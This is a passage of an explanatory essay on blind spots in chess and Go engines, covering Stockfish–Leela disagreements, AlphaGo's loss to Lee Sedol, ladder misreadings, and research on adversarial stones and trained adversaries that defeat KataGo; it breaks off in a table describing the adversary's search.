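Stockfish and Leela have had a common source of error since 2021. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) announced that Stockfish had started using a network trained on Leela's data. Stockfish 14 was the first release to benefit. For that version, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish.

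Leela's share seems to have grown in Stockfish 18 and 19, whose training relied heavily on Leela's evaluations. Stockfish still won't repeat all of Leela's mistakes, because its far smaller network can't reproduce everything in Leela's, and its much larger search can correct some of the errors it does pick up. Neither project seems to have published an estimate of how many errors the engines share, so the 90% above is only an illustration.

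A third engine may not help much to settle a disagreement. Ceres, which easily won two of the lower leagues in a recent championship season, can run Leela's networks. If it is using them, its agreement with Leela is mostly evidence about the search.

### Disagreement in championship games

The Top Chess Engine Championship ends with a 100-game match, the Superfinal. The engines play each opening twice, once with each colour. According to the results listed by Chessdom, 53 of the 100 games were decisive in season 27, which ended in January 2025. There were 57 in season 28, and 64 in season 29, when Reckless replaced Leela as Stockfish's opponent. Season 20, which ended in early 2021, had only 22.

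This doesn't mean the engines disagree more than they used to. According to Stockfish's own model, equal engines draw almost 99% of games from a level position. The African Chess Confederation's report on season 23 explains that the organisers therefore pick openings that favour one side. Some of these openings are so one-sided that each engine wins with the favoured colour.

The effect of the openings is visible within a single match. Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that the organisers of season 20 put the most unbalanced openings last. The first 70 games produced 10 wins, and the last 30 produced 12.

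The blog My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) lists 14 openings in which White won both games. These account for 28 of the season's 53 decisive games, and the engines may have agreed throughout that White was winning. One decisive game in season 28 was unrelated to evaluation, because Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably due to a bug (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025).

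The scores during the games are better evidence of disagreement. Leela Chess Zero's *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report* (2020) says that in the ninth game of the 2020 final, each engine's score favoured its own side. White and Black can't both be better, so at least one engine was wrong about which side was ahead. The game was a draw, so perhaps neither side had a real advantage.

A larger disagreement came in game 94 of season 27. Stockfish, playing White, was two pawns down in an ending with several pieces left, but its score was about +1.5, while Leela's was close to zero. By move 64, only eight pieces remained and Stockfish had found a winning line, but Leela's score stayed low until move 71. Leela gave up its last knight on move 79, and the game ended in a position that the tablebases list as a win.

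The blog calls gaps of this size "quite rare" in recent finals, based on one close observer's impression rather than a count. It also reports that Stockfish won three of the five openings in games 81 to 90 in long endings, where its score rose many moves before Leela's did. In one of these, Leela seemed to have a fortress, but Stockfish eventually drove away the bishop it depended on.

Stockfish isn't always right when the engines disagree. Earlier in season 27, it gave itself a winning score for a while in a queen-against-rook ending that was a fortress. In game 91 of season 28, by contrast, Leela's score stayed high after Stockfish's had dropped, and the game ended in a draw by the fifty-move rule.

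Drawn games can hide errors too. The organisers stop a game as a draw once both engines' scores have stayed near zero for several moves, so further play never tests whether those scores were right. In game 89 of season 27, Leela's score was too high for this rule, so the engines played on for 30 moves in a knight-against-bishop ending before the game was drawn.

### Rescoring positions that Stockfish calls equal

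Tournament games provide examples of disagreement but no rate over a defined set of positions. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) reports such a rate, although the study was designed to test whether human players get even results from positions that an engine evaluates as equal.

Park selected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero at a depth of 28 plies. Leela then evaluated each position by searching 800 nodes. Park counted the engines as agreeing if Leela's expected result was between −0.15 and 0.15, and they agreed on 1,660 of the 1,661. Leela's expected result was also in this range for all 200 positions in a random control.

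The criterion for agreement was much looser for Leela than for Stockfish, which makes the agreement less impressive. In Stockfish's 2026 model, 10 centipawns corresponds to an expected result of only about 0.01, while an expected result of 0.15 corresponds to roughly 60 centipawns. Leela's evaluation could therefore show a small but real advantage for one side and still count as agreement.

The choice of positions also made agreement likely. All of them come from popular openings, and Park kept only those where Stockfish's score was stable as the search got deeper. This removed many of the positions where a second engine would be most likely to disagree. Stockfish 18 was also trained on Leela's evaluations, so Leela was not an independent check.

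None of this is a flaw in the study, which needed only a rough check that its positions were level. But one exception in 1,661 doesn't show how often the engines disagree in general, let alone how often they are wrong.

### Finding out which engine is right

A disagreement is most informative when one score implies a win and the other a draw, and the gap remains after both engines have searched for longer. A gap between +3 and +6 is rarely worth investigating because both scores imply a win. A gap that disappears after another minute of search is also rarely worth investigating, except as a sign of how long the engines need to search.

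The gap doesn't show which engine is right. Trusting the stronger engine is a reasonable first guess, but an engine that is stronger over whole games can still be wrong about a particular position. When Sadmine and colleagues compared both engines with tablebases, each did better than the other in some endings.

Some disagreements between engines can be settled because the correct answer is known or can be proved. Plaskett's puzzle has a known solution, so Maharaj and colleagues could tell that Stockfish was right about it and Leela was wrong. In a fortress, a person can sometimes prove the draw by showing that the attacker cannot break through.

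Otherwise, someone has to follow the disputed lines until they reach a position with a known result. A single game isn't enough. Stockfish's win in game 94 shows that Leela's defence failed, but Leela may have missed a draw, in which case its low score was right for part of the game. Proving that the eight-piece position was won would require checking every defence, not only the one Leela chose. That is fairly practical with eight pieces, because any capture leads to a position in the seven-piece tablebases.

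In a middlegame, nobody can check every defence, but it is possible to test the more optimistic engine's evaluation by having it play the position against itself many times. If Stockfish gives White a 90% chance of winning but draws as Black in half of the games, its estimate was too high even as a forecast of its own play. If White wins nearly all of them, the forecast was good, but Stockfish may still be overlooking the same defence on both sides.

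## Go sequences that engines misread: AlphaGo's lost game and ladders

If an engine overlooks the same move for both sides, playing against itself won't expose the mistake. AlphaGo seems to have had this kind of blind spot in the fourth game of its 2016 match with Lee Sedol, which it lost after Lee played an unexpected move in the centre of the board. Neural Go engines have also misjudged ladders, long forced chases that are often the first tactic a beginner learns.

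### Move 78

Lee had lost the first three games. In the fourth, on 13 March, he played White, took secure territory early, let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework and invaded it late. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, notes that Lee had been trying this strategy without success since the second game. It seemed to be failing again, as AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*.

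Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two black stones. Google put the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. The figure presumably comes from AlphaGo's policy network, which DeepMind had trained on the games of strong human players and then improved through self-play.

With the example settings used earlier for the PUCT rule, the search first tries a move with a probability of 0.0001 after about 1.8 million visits, and tries it again after about 7 million. This version of AlphaGo examined about 100,000 positions a second, according to Okun's report of a 2017 talk by David Silver, the project's lead researcher. Judging by the clock times in Fan's *Game 5*, a commentary on the next game, it spent a little over a minute on a typical move. At that rate it examined about 7 million positions per move, so it had probably examined the wedge only a few times, if at all, before Lee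 played it. This is a rough estimate, because AlphaGo's real settings were different.

The low probability that the policy network gave the wedge explains why AlphaGo hadn't prepared a reply, but not why it then chose a bad one. After the wedge was played, AlphaGo had a full turn to search only positions that followed it. Either the policy network also gave too little probability to the right reply, or the value network misjudged the resulting positions.

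### From move 79 to move 87

During the game, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, posted that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79 and had not realised it until move 87. In a later post, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he clarified that he was referring only to the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87". AlphaGo therefore played three more moves (81, 83 and 85) before that output fell sharply.

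The search described in Silver (2016) combined the network's output with the results of simulated games, so AlphaGo's overall estimate may have started to fall at a slightly different point than the network's output did.

AlphaGo then played several moves that baffled commentators. According to The Verge's *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back* (2016), they wondered whether these were mistakes or unusual strategies that would pay off later, as others had earlier in the match. 9to5Google quotes Mile Gu of Nanyang Technological University, who explained that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, so when every reasonable move had a low chance, it played moves that would turn the game around unless the opponent answered at exactly the right point.

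The averaging in the search could produce this behaviour. Suppose every sensible move leaves AlphaGo with a 15% chance of winning. A crude threat leaves it with 10% if the opponent finds the one correct answer, and with 90% otherwise. If nine-tenths of the search's visits after the threat go to the correct answer, the threat averages 18% and looks like the best move. A professional immediately answers it correctly, and AlphaGo's chance drops to 10%. With more visits, the average should fall towards 10%, so averaging can't explain moves that the search could easily have refuted.

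AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves. Silver's team already knew that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what they called a delusion, a misjudgment that persisted for tens of moves. Silver had predicted a 4–1 result for that reason. In a statement published by beSUCCESS, he said it was hard to find the holes in AlphaGo's knowledge "from internal evaluations alone".

The fifth game shows how hard it is for observers to recognise a delusion. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its stones die, which looked like another blunder. Fan studied the program's data and found that its estimated win rate had barely changed. This estimate was justified, because AlphaGo got compensation at the bottom of the board and won. The estimate had also stayed high for several moves in game four, when it was wrong.

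### Whether the wedge works

Michael Redmond, an American professional who commented on the match, called move 78 "really brilliant" on the day. Garlock reports that by the next day, after reviewing the game carefully, Redmond was convinced that the move did not work. Members of DeepMind's team had gone over the key points with him and were still trying to understand why AlphaGo had answered badly.

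Other professionals disagreed at first about the wedge. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread started by apetresc (2016), another player reported that two professional commentators could not make the wedge work against correct play, while the Chinese champion Gu Li had called it divine. Gu and Ke Jie, another leading Chinese professional, were said to have found variations that favoured Lee. But a later poster pointed out that their broadcasts didn't cover Black's strongest reply, directly below the wedge.

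Later engine analysis supports the sceptics. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with KataGo, which still gave Black a comfortable lead after the wedge. In an informal test of an early Leela Zero network, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaGo's self-taught successor, the search never considered the wedge in about five million visits. After the wedge was played, Leela Zero made the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83, including the mistake on move 79. It then chose a different move and won as Black against itself. This win is weak evidence that Black was still winning, because the same network also chose White's moves.

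Lee's wedge at move 78 probably worked only because AlphaGo replied incorrectly, though this evidence does not prove it. If so, AlphaGo's 70% estimate of its winning chances was reasonable when Lee played the wedge and became wrong only after that reply.

### What DeepMind changed

In June 2016 Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's programmers, discussed the mistake in a talk at Leiden University. According to notes posted in wineandgolover's thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Huang's slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. One was the horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the search tree. The other was a weakness of the value network, caused by too few similar positions in its training data. By the time of the talk, the latest version answered move 78 correctly, apparently thanks mostly to more training.

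DeepMind also looked for other gaps. *Exploring the Frontiers of Knowledge (Demis Hassabis)*, by Uberdude, reports a March 2017 talk in which Hassabis described an "anti-AlphaGo", a program designed to choose moves that AlphaGo did not explore. Uberdude's account doesn't establish whether this program or ordinary training corrected the answer to move 78.

A correct answer in that one position is limited evidence that the weakness was fixed in general. In a quote published by The Verge, Hassabis said in 2017 that the team was confident AlphaGo had become better in such situations, but would not know for sure until AlphaGo played a master like Ke Jie.

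By May 2017 DeepMind was training both networks on games that earlier versions had played against themselves, and Okun reports that the new version could give the one that played Lee a handicap of three stones. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, beat the version that played Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training, according to Google DeepMind (2017). These results show that AlphaGo became stronger, but they don't measure how many blind spots remained.

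### A ladder, move by move

In a ladder, a player tries to save a group that has only one liberty left, and the opponent reduces it to one liberty again after every move. The notation (4,5) means the point in the fourth column from the left and the fifth row from the bottom. White has a stone at (4,4), and Black has stones to its left at (3,4), below it at (4,3), and at (3,5). Black plays to the right of the white stone, at (5,4), leaving White's stone with one liberty at (4,5), directly above it.

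| Ply | Move | White's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White (4,5) | (5,5) and (4,6) |
| 2 | Black (4,6) | (5,5) |
| 3 | White (5,5) | (6,5) and (5,6) |
| 4 | Black (6,5) | (5,6) |
| 5 | White (5,6) | (6,6) and (5,7) |
| 6 | Black (5,7) | (6,6) |

White must extend the group or Black will capture it. Black can leave the group with one liberty in two ways, but only one works. If Black played (5,6) at ply 4, White would extend to (6,5) and have three liberties, enough to escape.

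After ply 5, the position has the same shape as after ply 1, shifted one column to the right and one row up. The chase therefore continues diagonally across the board. If nothing is in the way, White reaches the top edge at ply 57, and Black captures 30 stones at ply 58.

If White has an extra stone at (16,16), in the opposite corner, the fleeing group connects to it at ply 45, has three liberties, and escapes. Black is left with two strings of weak stones, many of which White can attack two at a time. If the extra stone is four rows away, at (16,12), the chase passes it without contact and Black captures the whole group.

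People can follow a ladder's diagonal by eye and check what it runs into, without working through all 58 plies. Strong players rarely play a ladder out, because the player who would lose it plays elsewhere.

### Why ladders are hard for networks and search

The usual Go network processes the board in layers, and each layer combines information from a point and its immediate neighbours. Information from (16,16) needs about 12 layers to reach (4,4). Large networks have more than enough layers, but they must also learn to pass the relevant information along the right diagonal. Moving a stone a few points off the ladder's path can change the result, so a network that has learned most of the pattern can still get the answer wrong, as in Nim.

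Ladders are hard for search because the result lies dozens of plies away, and the search has to decide at every ply whether to continue, even though the rule for each step is simple. If it sends 90% of its visits down the correct move at each ply, about one visit in 115 reaches ply 45. At 80%, about one in 23,000 does. If the value network misjudges the positions along the way, the search may also stop exploring the ladder before it reaches the decisive stone.

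Wang and colleagues report, based largely on discussions with KataGo's creator, David Wu, that many engines have had trouble telling when a ladder works. The errors are most common early in training and with little search, but they still occur with thousands of visits per move.

ELF OpenGo, an open-source engine in the style of AlphaZero, often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Yet ELF won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Either the professionals found no way to exploit the weakness, or ELF was strong enough elsewhere to make up for it.

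Leela Zero probably had similar trouble with ladders. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, notes that Leela Zero and ELF could run each other's networks, and that Leela Zero trained on some of ELF's data. This overlap in design and training data doesn't show how often Leela Zero misread ladders.

### KataGo's ladder input

KataGo uses a separate routine, written in ordinary code, to work out which stones a ladder can capture, and gives the network a map of them along with the board. Such a routine can be fast because it only has to follow one move for the defender and at most two for the attacker at each step, and it doesn't have to evaluate the rest of the game.

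The network then only has to learn what a working ladder means for the position. The routine can run again for each new position in the search, so it can also detect when a distant stone has changed the result.

Wang and colleagues consider the problem solved in KataGo, but they point out that this kind of repair requires someone to know about the flaw and be able to write a program for it. Ladders suit this method unusually well, but a chase that gives the defender several choices at each step quickly becomes much harder to code.

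KataGo later beat ELF in 246 of 400 games when both had nine seconds per move, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. The engines differed in many ways besides the ladder input, so this result doesn't show how much that input helped.

Some forced sequences are still too difficult for strong engines. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* notes that one notoriously hard problem in the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron* still has no definitive answer, despite attempts to analyse it with engines like AlphaZero.

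### Liberties of very large groups

Engines occasionally miss that they or their opponents can capture stones on the next move. Wang and colleagues know of cases involving very large groups in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate human player would easily judge correctly, but they give no failure rate.

Counting a group's liberties means adding up the empty points along its whole length. A network that works through neighbouring points has to pass the count from stone to stone, so longer groups take more steps. Counting doesn't involve a long sequence of moves, so searching deeper isn't the natural remedy.

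KataGo again uses ordinary code, this time to count the liberties and give the network the numbers as input. This reduces the problem, but the network may not use the numbers correctly, and KataGo still misjudged cyclic groups.

### The Flying Dagger opening

Other mistakes come from openings in which a player has to know or find a strange move. The best-known example is the Flying Dagger, a corner opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. Some of its variations are extremely complicated, and a player who misses a crucial move of this kind ends up at a disadvantage.

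This resembles the problem with move 78, because a move that looks wrong gets a low policy probability and few visits. For ladders, Wu's team had supplied the answer as an input, but it could not do so here because no short rule covers all the variations. Instead, it added many of them directly to KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that other engines still played some of the variations poorly.

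### Mirror Go

In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. If White copies Black until the end, the two sides have nearly equal areas, and White's bonus for moving second decides the game. Black therefore has to break the symmetry, for example by using the centre, the only point with no mirror image.

Self-play doesn't normally include an opponent who copies every move, so training does little to teach the network a counter-strategy. A counter-strategy is often unnecessary, because games are long enough that a move which is good for ordinary reasons will usually also make copying fail. Copying can win an occasional game when no such move comes up, but Wang and colleagues do not consider this a consistent weakness.

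### A position KataGo loses to itself

Wang and colleagues also constructed a position by hand that is trivial for a person but difficult for KataGo. It is Black's move, and Black has several separate columns of stones. If Black connects them all, they surround a large white group on the right, which Black can then capture to win.

Black can always do this with a simple rule. Two empty points separate each pair of neighbouring columns. If White plays on one of them, Black plays on the other and connects the columns. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two columns that are still apart. When KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost as Black in 40% of games.

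Wang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is following the rule through a long sequence without a single mistake. If Black ignores one of White's threats, White fills the second gap and Black loses. If Black had to answer 20 such threats and had an independent 2.5% chance of missing each one, Black would lose about 40% of the games.

The position is quite unlike anything in a real game, and these losses don't show that an opponent could steer KataGo into such a position from an empty board.

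## Go positions changed by a meaningless stone

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from real games, rather than constructing them by hand, and added one or two stones that should make no difference. Strong Go engines that had evaluated the original position correctly then evaluated the new one incorrectly or chose a losing move.

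Lan and colleagues contrast these errors with misread ladders, which also occur in ordinary positions. In the cases described here, the engine gets the ordinary position right and goes wrong only when an irrelevant stone is added.

### What counts as a meaningless stone

Once territory is secure in Go, it rarely changes hands, and playing a stone inside it usually just wastes a turn. Under area scoring, a player who fills a point of their own territory still scores one point for it, and a stone placed deep inside the opponent's territory is usually dead.

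The attack adds either a single stone and a pass, or one black and one white stone, so the same player is to move as before. To decide whether the change matters, the researchers used a stronger "examiner", which was KataGo with a large network and 800 visits per position. Let V(s) be the examiner's win probability, from 0 to 1, for the player to move in the original position *s*, and let *s′* be the position with the added stones. The two positions count as equivalent if

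|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

When the attack adds two stones, each must also pass this test on its own. Every added stone must lie on a point that the network confidently assigns to one side's territory.

The added stones might fool the examiner too, since its network may share the target's weaknesses. The researchers therefore had it also search the new position after the move that had been best in the original one, and use the higher of its two estimates. If it gave Black a 30% chance of winning without this hint but 92% with it, it used 92%.

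An attack on the evaluation succeeds if the engine's win probability differs from the examiner's by at most 0.15 before the change and by at least 0.5 afterwards. An attack on the move succeeds if the engine's choice lowers the win probability by at most 0.15 before the change and by at least 0.5 afterwards, for example from 90% to 40%. The original move must still be good in the new position, and the new move must already have been bad in the old one.

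### Narrowing the search

An average game has about 600,000 changed positions to test, far too many to search with 800 visits each, so Lan and colleagues found two shortcuts.

The first is to work backwards from the end of the game. If a point is still worth playing late on, it was probably worth playing one move earlier too, so the program doesn't test it again as a possible wasted move.

The second is to let the target engine screen the candidates. Let v(s′) be the target's win probability for the new position. If the attack on the evaluation succeeds, then

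|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The examiner has already computed V(s), so the program only needs the target's estimate to check whether the left side reaches 0.4. This check rules out more than 99% of the candidates, and the examiner searches only the rest. The method was usually more than 100 times faster than testing every candidate.

### A group that KataGo forgets to kill

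One example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1, on the bottom edge, and KataGo chooses this move with 50 visits. (These coordinates work as in chess but skip the letter I.)

Lan and colleagues added one stone at B19, on the top edge, and one at P1, ten columns to the right of E1. KataGo then played E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain at E1 and probably loses the game. The policy network gave E1 such a low probability that 50 visits were too few to show how good the move was.

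### Results without search

The researchers attacked KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI on 99 games played by AlphaGo versions and human professionals. The table gives the percentage of games in which they found at least one harmful change when the engines used only their networks. They tried two stones only if one had failed, so the two-stone columns also count the games in which one stone was enough.

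| Engine | Evaluation, one stone | Evaluation, up to two | Move, one stone | Move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

KataGo was by far the strongest of the four and the hardest to trick into a losing move, but its evaluation was easier to upset than Leela Zero's. Playing strength therefore doesn't predict this kind of robustness very well.

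Games by amateurs were about as easy to attack as the others. The hardest to attack were those in which AlphaGo Master, a 2017 version of AlphaGo, beat human champions. The researchers suspected that one-sided games leave less room for errors, since a player who is far ahead can usually make a bad move and still win. To test this, they generated games between a strong and a weak version of KataGo. When the weak version had only five visits per move, the one-stone attack on moves failed in all 20 games.

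### Results with search

Search is slow, so the researchers tested it only with KataGo, on 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero.

| Visits | Evaluation, one stone | Evaluation, up to two | Move, one stone | Move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

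A very small search made KataGo's moves easier to attack, probably because it followed the network's mistaken values but was too small to correct them. At 50 visits, one stone rarely produced a losing move, but two still did in 13 of the 19 games. The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but in the table that figure is for evaluations.

These percentages describe the worst position the attack could find in each game. Against the engine without search, the attack tested about 1,000 positions per game on average before it found an evaluation error. Against the engine at 50 visits, it tested about 90,000 per game to find losing moves and still failed in six games. A wasted stone chosen at random would therefore almost never cause such a blunder.

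The experiment stops at 50 visits, so it doesn't show how much search would defeat the attack. The paper includes one successful attack at 100 visits. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, sets a limit of 500 visits per move, ten times the experiment's maximum. The examiner's correct answers at 800 visits don't settle the question either, because the examiner had the hint. Lan and colleagues point out that MuZero, a later DeepMind system, was superhuman with 50 visits, but they didn't measure KataGo's strength at that setting.

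### Checking the mistakes with people

Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu (a solid club player) to 5 dan (a strong amateur), looked at 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed on the rest after more thought and discussion.

They also compared the engine's moves before and after the change. When the engine used only its network, they could tell every time that the new move threw away a win. When it used search, they could tell only 70% of the time, because search had removed the most obvious mistakes. The paper describes the errors as obvious even to beginners, but none of the three was a beginner, and they all saw the correct move alongside the wrong one.

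A test on NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal, used a weak program as the judge. The target network had beaten this program in all 1,000 games they played. Yet in half of the 20 games tested, adding a move made the network make a mistake that the weak program could identify.

### The misleading move history

Wang and colleagues objected that the altered positions are unrealistic because KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board position. The added stones come at the end of that move history, so KataGo appears to have just wasted a turn.

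In the example's game record, Black ignores E1 to play a worthless stone, and White then also wastes a move instead of rescuing the group. When strong players both ignore a spot like this, playing there is usually not urgent. The network may have learned this pattern from self-play, where it normally holds.

Lan and colleagues had found evidence of this themselves. When they gave the network a record with E3 as White's last real move, it chose E1 even without search. As a simple repair, they then averaged the policy for the actual record with the policy for a record that ends in different moves. Without search, this cut the success rate of the attack on moves from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The averaging made KataGo more robust than a search of 25 visits did.

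The move history therefore explains part of the failure. The repair doesn't show how large that part is, because half of the average still comes from the misleading record.

KataGo has an option that limits the influence of what its configuration file calls "bad or bogus" earlier moves. It is on by default for analysis and off for play. Repeating the attack with this option on would show how many errors come from the stones themselves, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

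### What the errors still show

Wang and colleagues also object that an opponent cannot place stones for KataGo. An opponent that could do so would have easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a game into the positions they found. Wang and colleagues instead trained an opponent that wins by legal play.

The objections limit what the attack shows about KataGo's games, but the network's evaluation is still wrong. Apart from the rules against repeating a position, the result of perfect play in Go depends only on the stones and whose turn it is, not on the order in which the stones were played. If the order changes the score, the network has learned a habit of strong players rather than a fact about the position.

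The thresholds also guarantee that the engine contradicts itself. In every successful attack on the evaluation, its own two win probabilities differ by at least

0.5 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.25

or 25 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than a contradiction between a board and its rotation, because only the examiner and the three amateurs vouch for the two positions being equivalent.

The problem could affect engine reviews of amateur games. Amateurs often overlook urgent moves, so their game records can mislead the network in the same way. This is presumably why KataGo ignores earlier moves by default during analysis.

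Later work has mostly addressed related questions. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied agents whose environment changes after training and found that simple changes to the algorithm helped even with little search. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) adds random stones to positions from 200 KataGo games and measures each position's complexity by how the engine reacts. Trying 100 random stones instead of one barely changes the average results. This is compatible with Lan and colleagues' findings, because a rare stone that causes a blunder has little effect on an average.

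### The eight symmetries of the board

The rules of Go guarantee that rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position, so there is no need to argue that the two are equivalent. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) counts eight symmetries: four rotations (one of which leaves the board unchanged) and four reflections. Every Go position has all eight versions, whereas Fluri and colleagues could test rotations in chess only on boards without pawns.

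Developers have tried several ways to make a network score the eight versions alike:

- They can train the network on all eight versions of each position, as DeepMind did before AlphaZero, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).
- They can build the symmetry into the network by forcing some of its weights to be equal. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) did this for reflections, which cut the number of separate weights about eightfold.
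- They can run the network on all eight versions and combine the results, as in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019).

Built-in symmetry has not become standard. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* had plenty of data, so it didn't train on rotated versions of its positions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) picked a random version of each training position for its 9-by-9 Go experiments.

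KataGo puts the board in one of eight orientations at random each time it runs its network. A search of 400 positions therefore scores about 50 in each orientation. By default, KataGo uses only one orientation for the position where the search starts, but an optional setting averages several.

### How averaging hides contradictions

An engine that averages over all eight versions always passes a symmetry check. Its score is

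v̄(s) = (v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(s₈)) / 8

where s₁ to s₈ are the eight versions of the board. Rotating the board only changes the order of the terms, so the average stays the same. Suppose the network gives Black 70% in seven orientations and 10% in the eighth. The engine reports 62.5% for all eight boards, although its network contradicts itself by 60 percentage points.

Averaging the scores from all eight orientations can make the result more accurate if their errors differ, but it cannot remove an error they all share. With KataGo's random orientations, a rotated board can still get a different score. The same board can also get a different score on a second run, so the contradiction looks like ordinary random variation.

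KataGo also hides some contradictions between moves that are equivalent on a symmetric board. Since version 1.9.0, it has searched only one move from each equivalent set and copied the results to the others, according to *New Neural Net Architecture!*, a page of KataGo's release notes.

In the thread *Why different winrate in symmetrical point?*, a user of the Online Go Server describes an automatic review of a symmetric board. The review chose G5 as the best move but scored the equivalent moves E7, C5 and E3 about 0.3 to 0.5 points worse. Another user explained that the program evaluated each move separately with a small search, and that the scores would become equal with more time.

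That is a small difference from a single position. No published study seems to have measured how much a Go engine's scores vary across the board's eight orientations. *TsuGO* (2026) ran a similar test on language models solving Go problems presented as text. On average, they were consistent in 60.0% of cases when the board was rotated 180 degrees and 64.4% when it was reflected horizontally, but these models work too differently from Go engines for the numbers to apply to both. KataGo's random orientation can be switched off, so the experiment that Fluri and colleagues ran on Leela should be easy to repeat in Go.

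## Training an opponent to defeat KataGo

An engine can misjudge many positions and still win nearly all its games if no opponent knows how to reach those positions. Wang and colleagues tested whether an opponent could learn to reach them through legal play. They trained a Go program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman KataGo, but a novice can beat it.

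### Exploitability and the best response

The best counter-strategy to a particular engine is called its best response, and its results determine the engine's exploitability. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and let *v* be Black's result when both sides play perfectly. If the best response averages u_B as Black and u_W as White, it gains u_B − v with Black and u_W + v with White compared with perfect play. The average gain is

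exploitability = (u_B + u_W)/2 = 2p − 1

where *p* is the share of games that the best response wins when it plays each colour equally often. Perfect play already guarantees half the games, so *p* is at least 0.5 and exploitability lies between 0 and 1.

Nobody can compute a best response in Go, but researchers can train an opponent and use its win rate to set a lower bound on the engine's exploitability. If the opponent wins a share *p* of its games against the engine, the exploitability is at least 2*p* − 1.

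Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) developed a general method for training an opponent to beat a particular engine in *Approximate Exploitability*. If the engine never changes, it can be treated as part of the environment, so learning to beat it is a single-player problem. Their program trains much like AlphaZero, but its search predicts the engine's moves with the engine's own policy network. Against players that moved at random, it achieved at least 95% of the best possible result in most of the games they tried.

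Timbers and colleagues then attacked two versions of AlphaZero at Go, each using 800 simulations per move. The stronger version won 77% of the games between the two, but lost about 40% of its games to the trained opponent, while the weaker version lost only about 20%. They take this as a sign that head-to-head results can hide an engine's weaknesses.

Neither result proves any exploitability by the formula above, though, because both win rates are below one half. The opponent's win rate rose to around 90% when it trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation, then 10, 50 and so on up to 800. The original difference may therefore reflect how hard each version's weaknesses were to find rather than how serious they were.

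Wang and colleagues report that this method won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 simulations. They estimate that this AlphaZero was somewhere between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman, so the experiment didn't show whether a clearly superhuman engine would be as easy to exploit.

### How the adversary learns

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary in games against a frozen KataGo rather than through self-play. They trained it only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

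The researchers assumed that an attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but cannot see its weights. Anyone with a copy of the engine has at least this much access. The adversary therefore started from random weights instead of a copy of KataGo's. Its network was also small, needing about 1/48 as much computation per position as the main victim's network.

Ordinary tree search uses one network to predict both players' moves, which works badly against an opponent that plays very differently. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that fails only if the victim plays one particular reply, and the victim's policy gives that reply a probability of 5%. An ordinary search that finds the reply will concentrate on it and score the trap as worthless. A search that samples replies from the victim's own policy will estimate that the trap works about 95% of the time.

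Wang and colleagues call their version adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. On its own turns, the adversary chooses which moves to examine with the usual PUCT rule. On the victim's turns, it predicts the reply in one of several ways:

| Variant | How it predicts the victim's reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Draws a move from the victim's policy network | One run of the victim's network |
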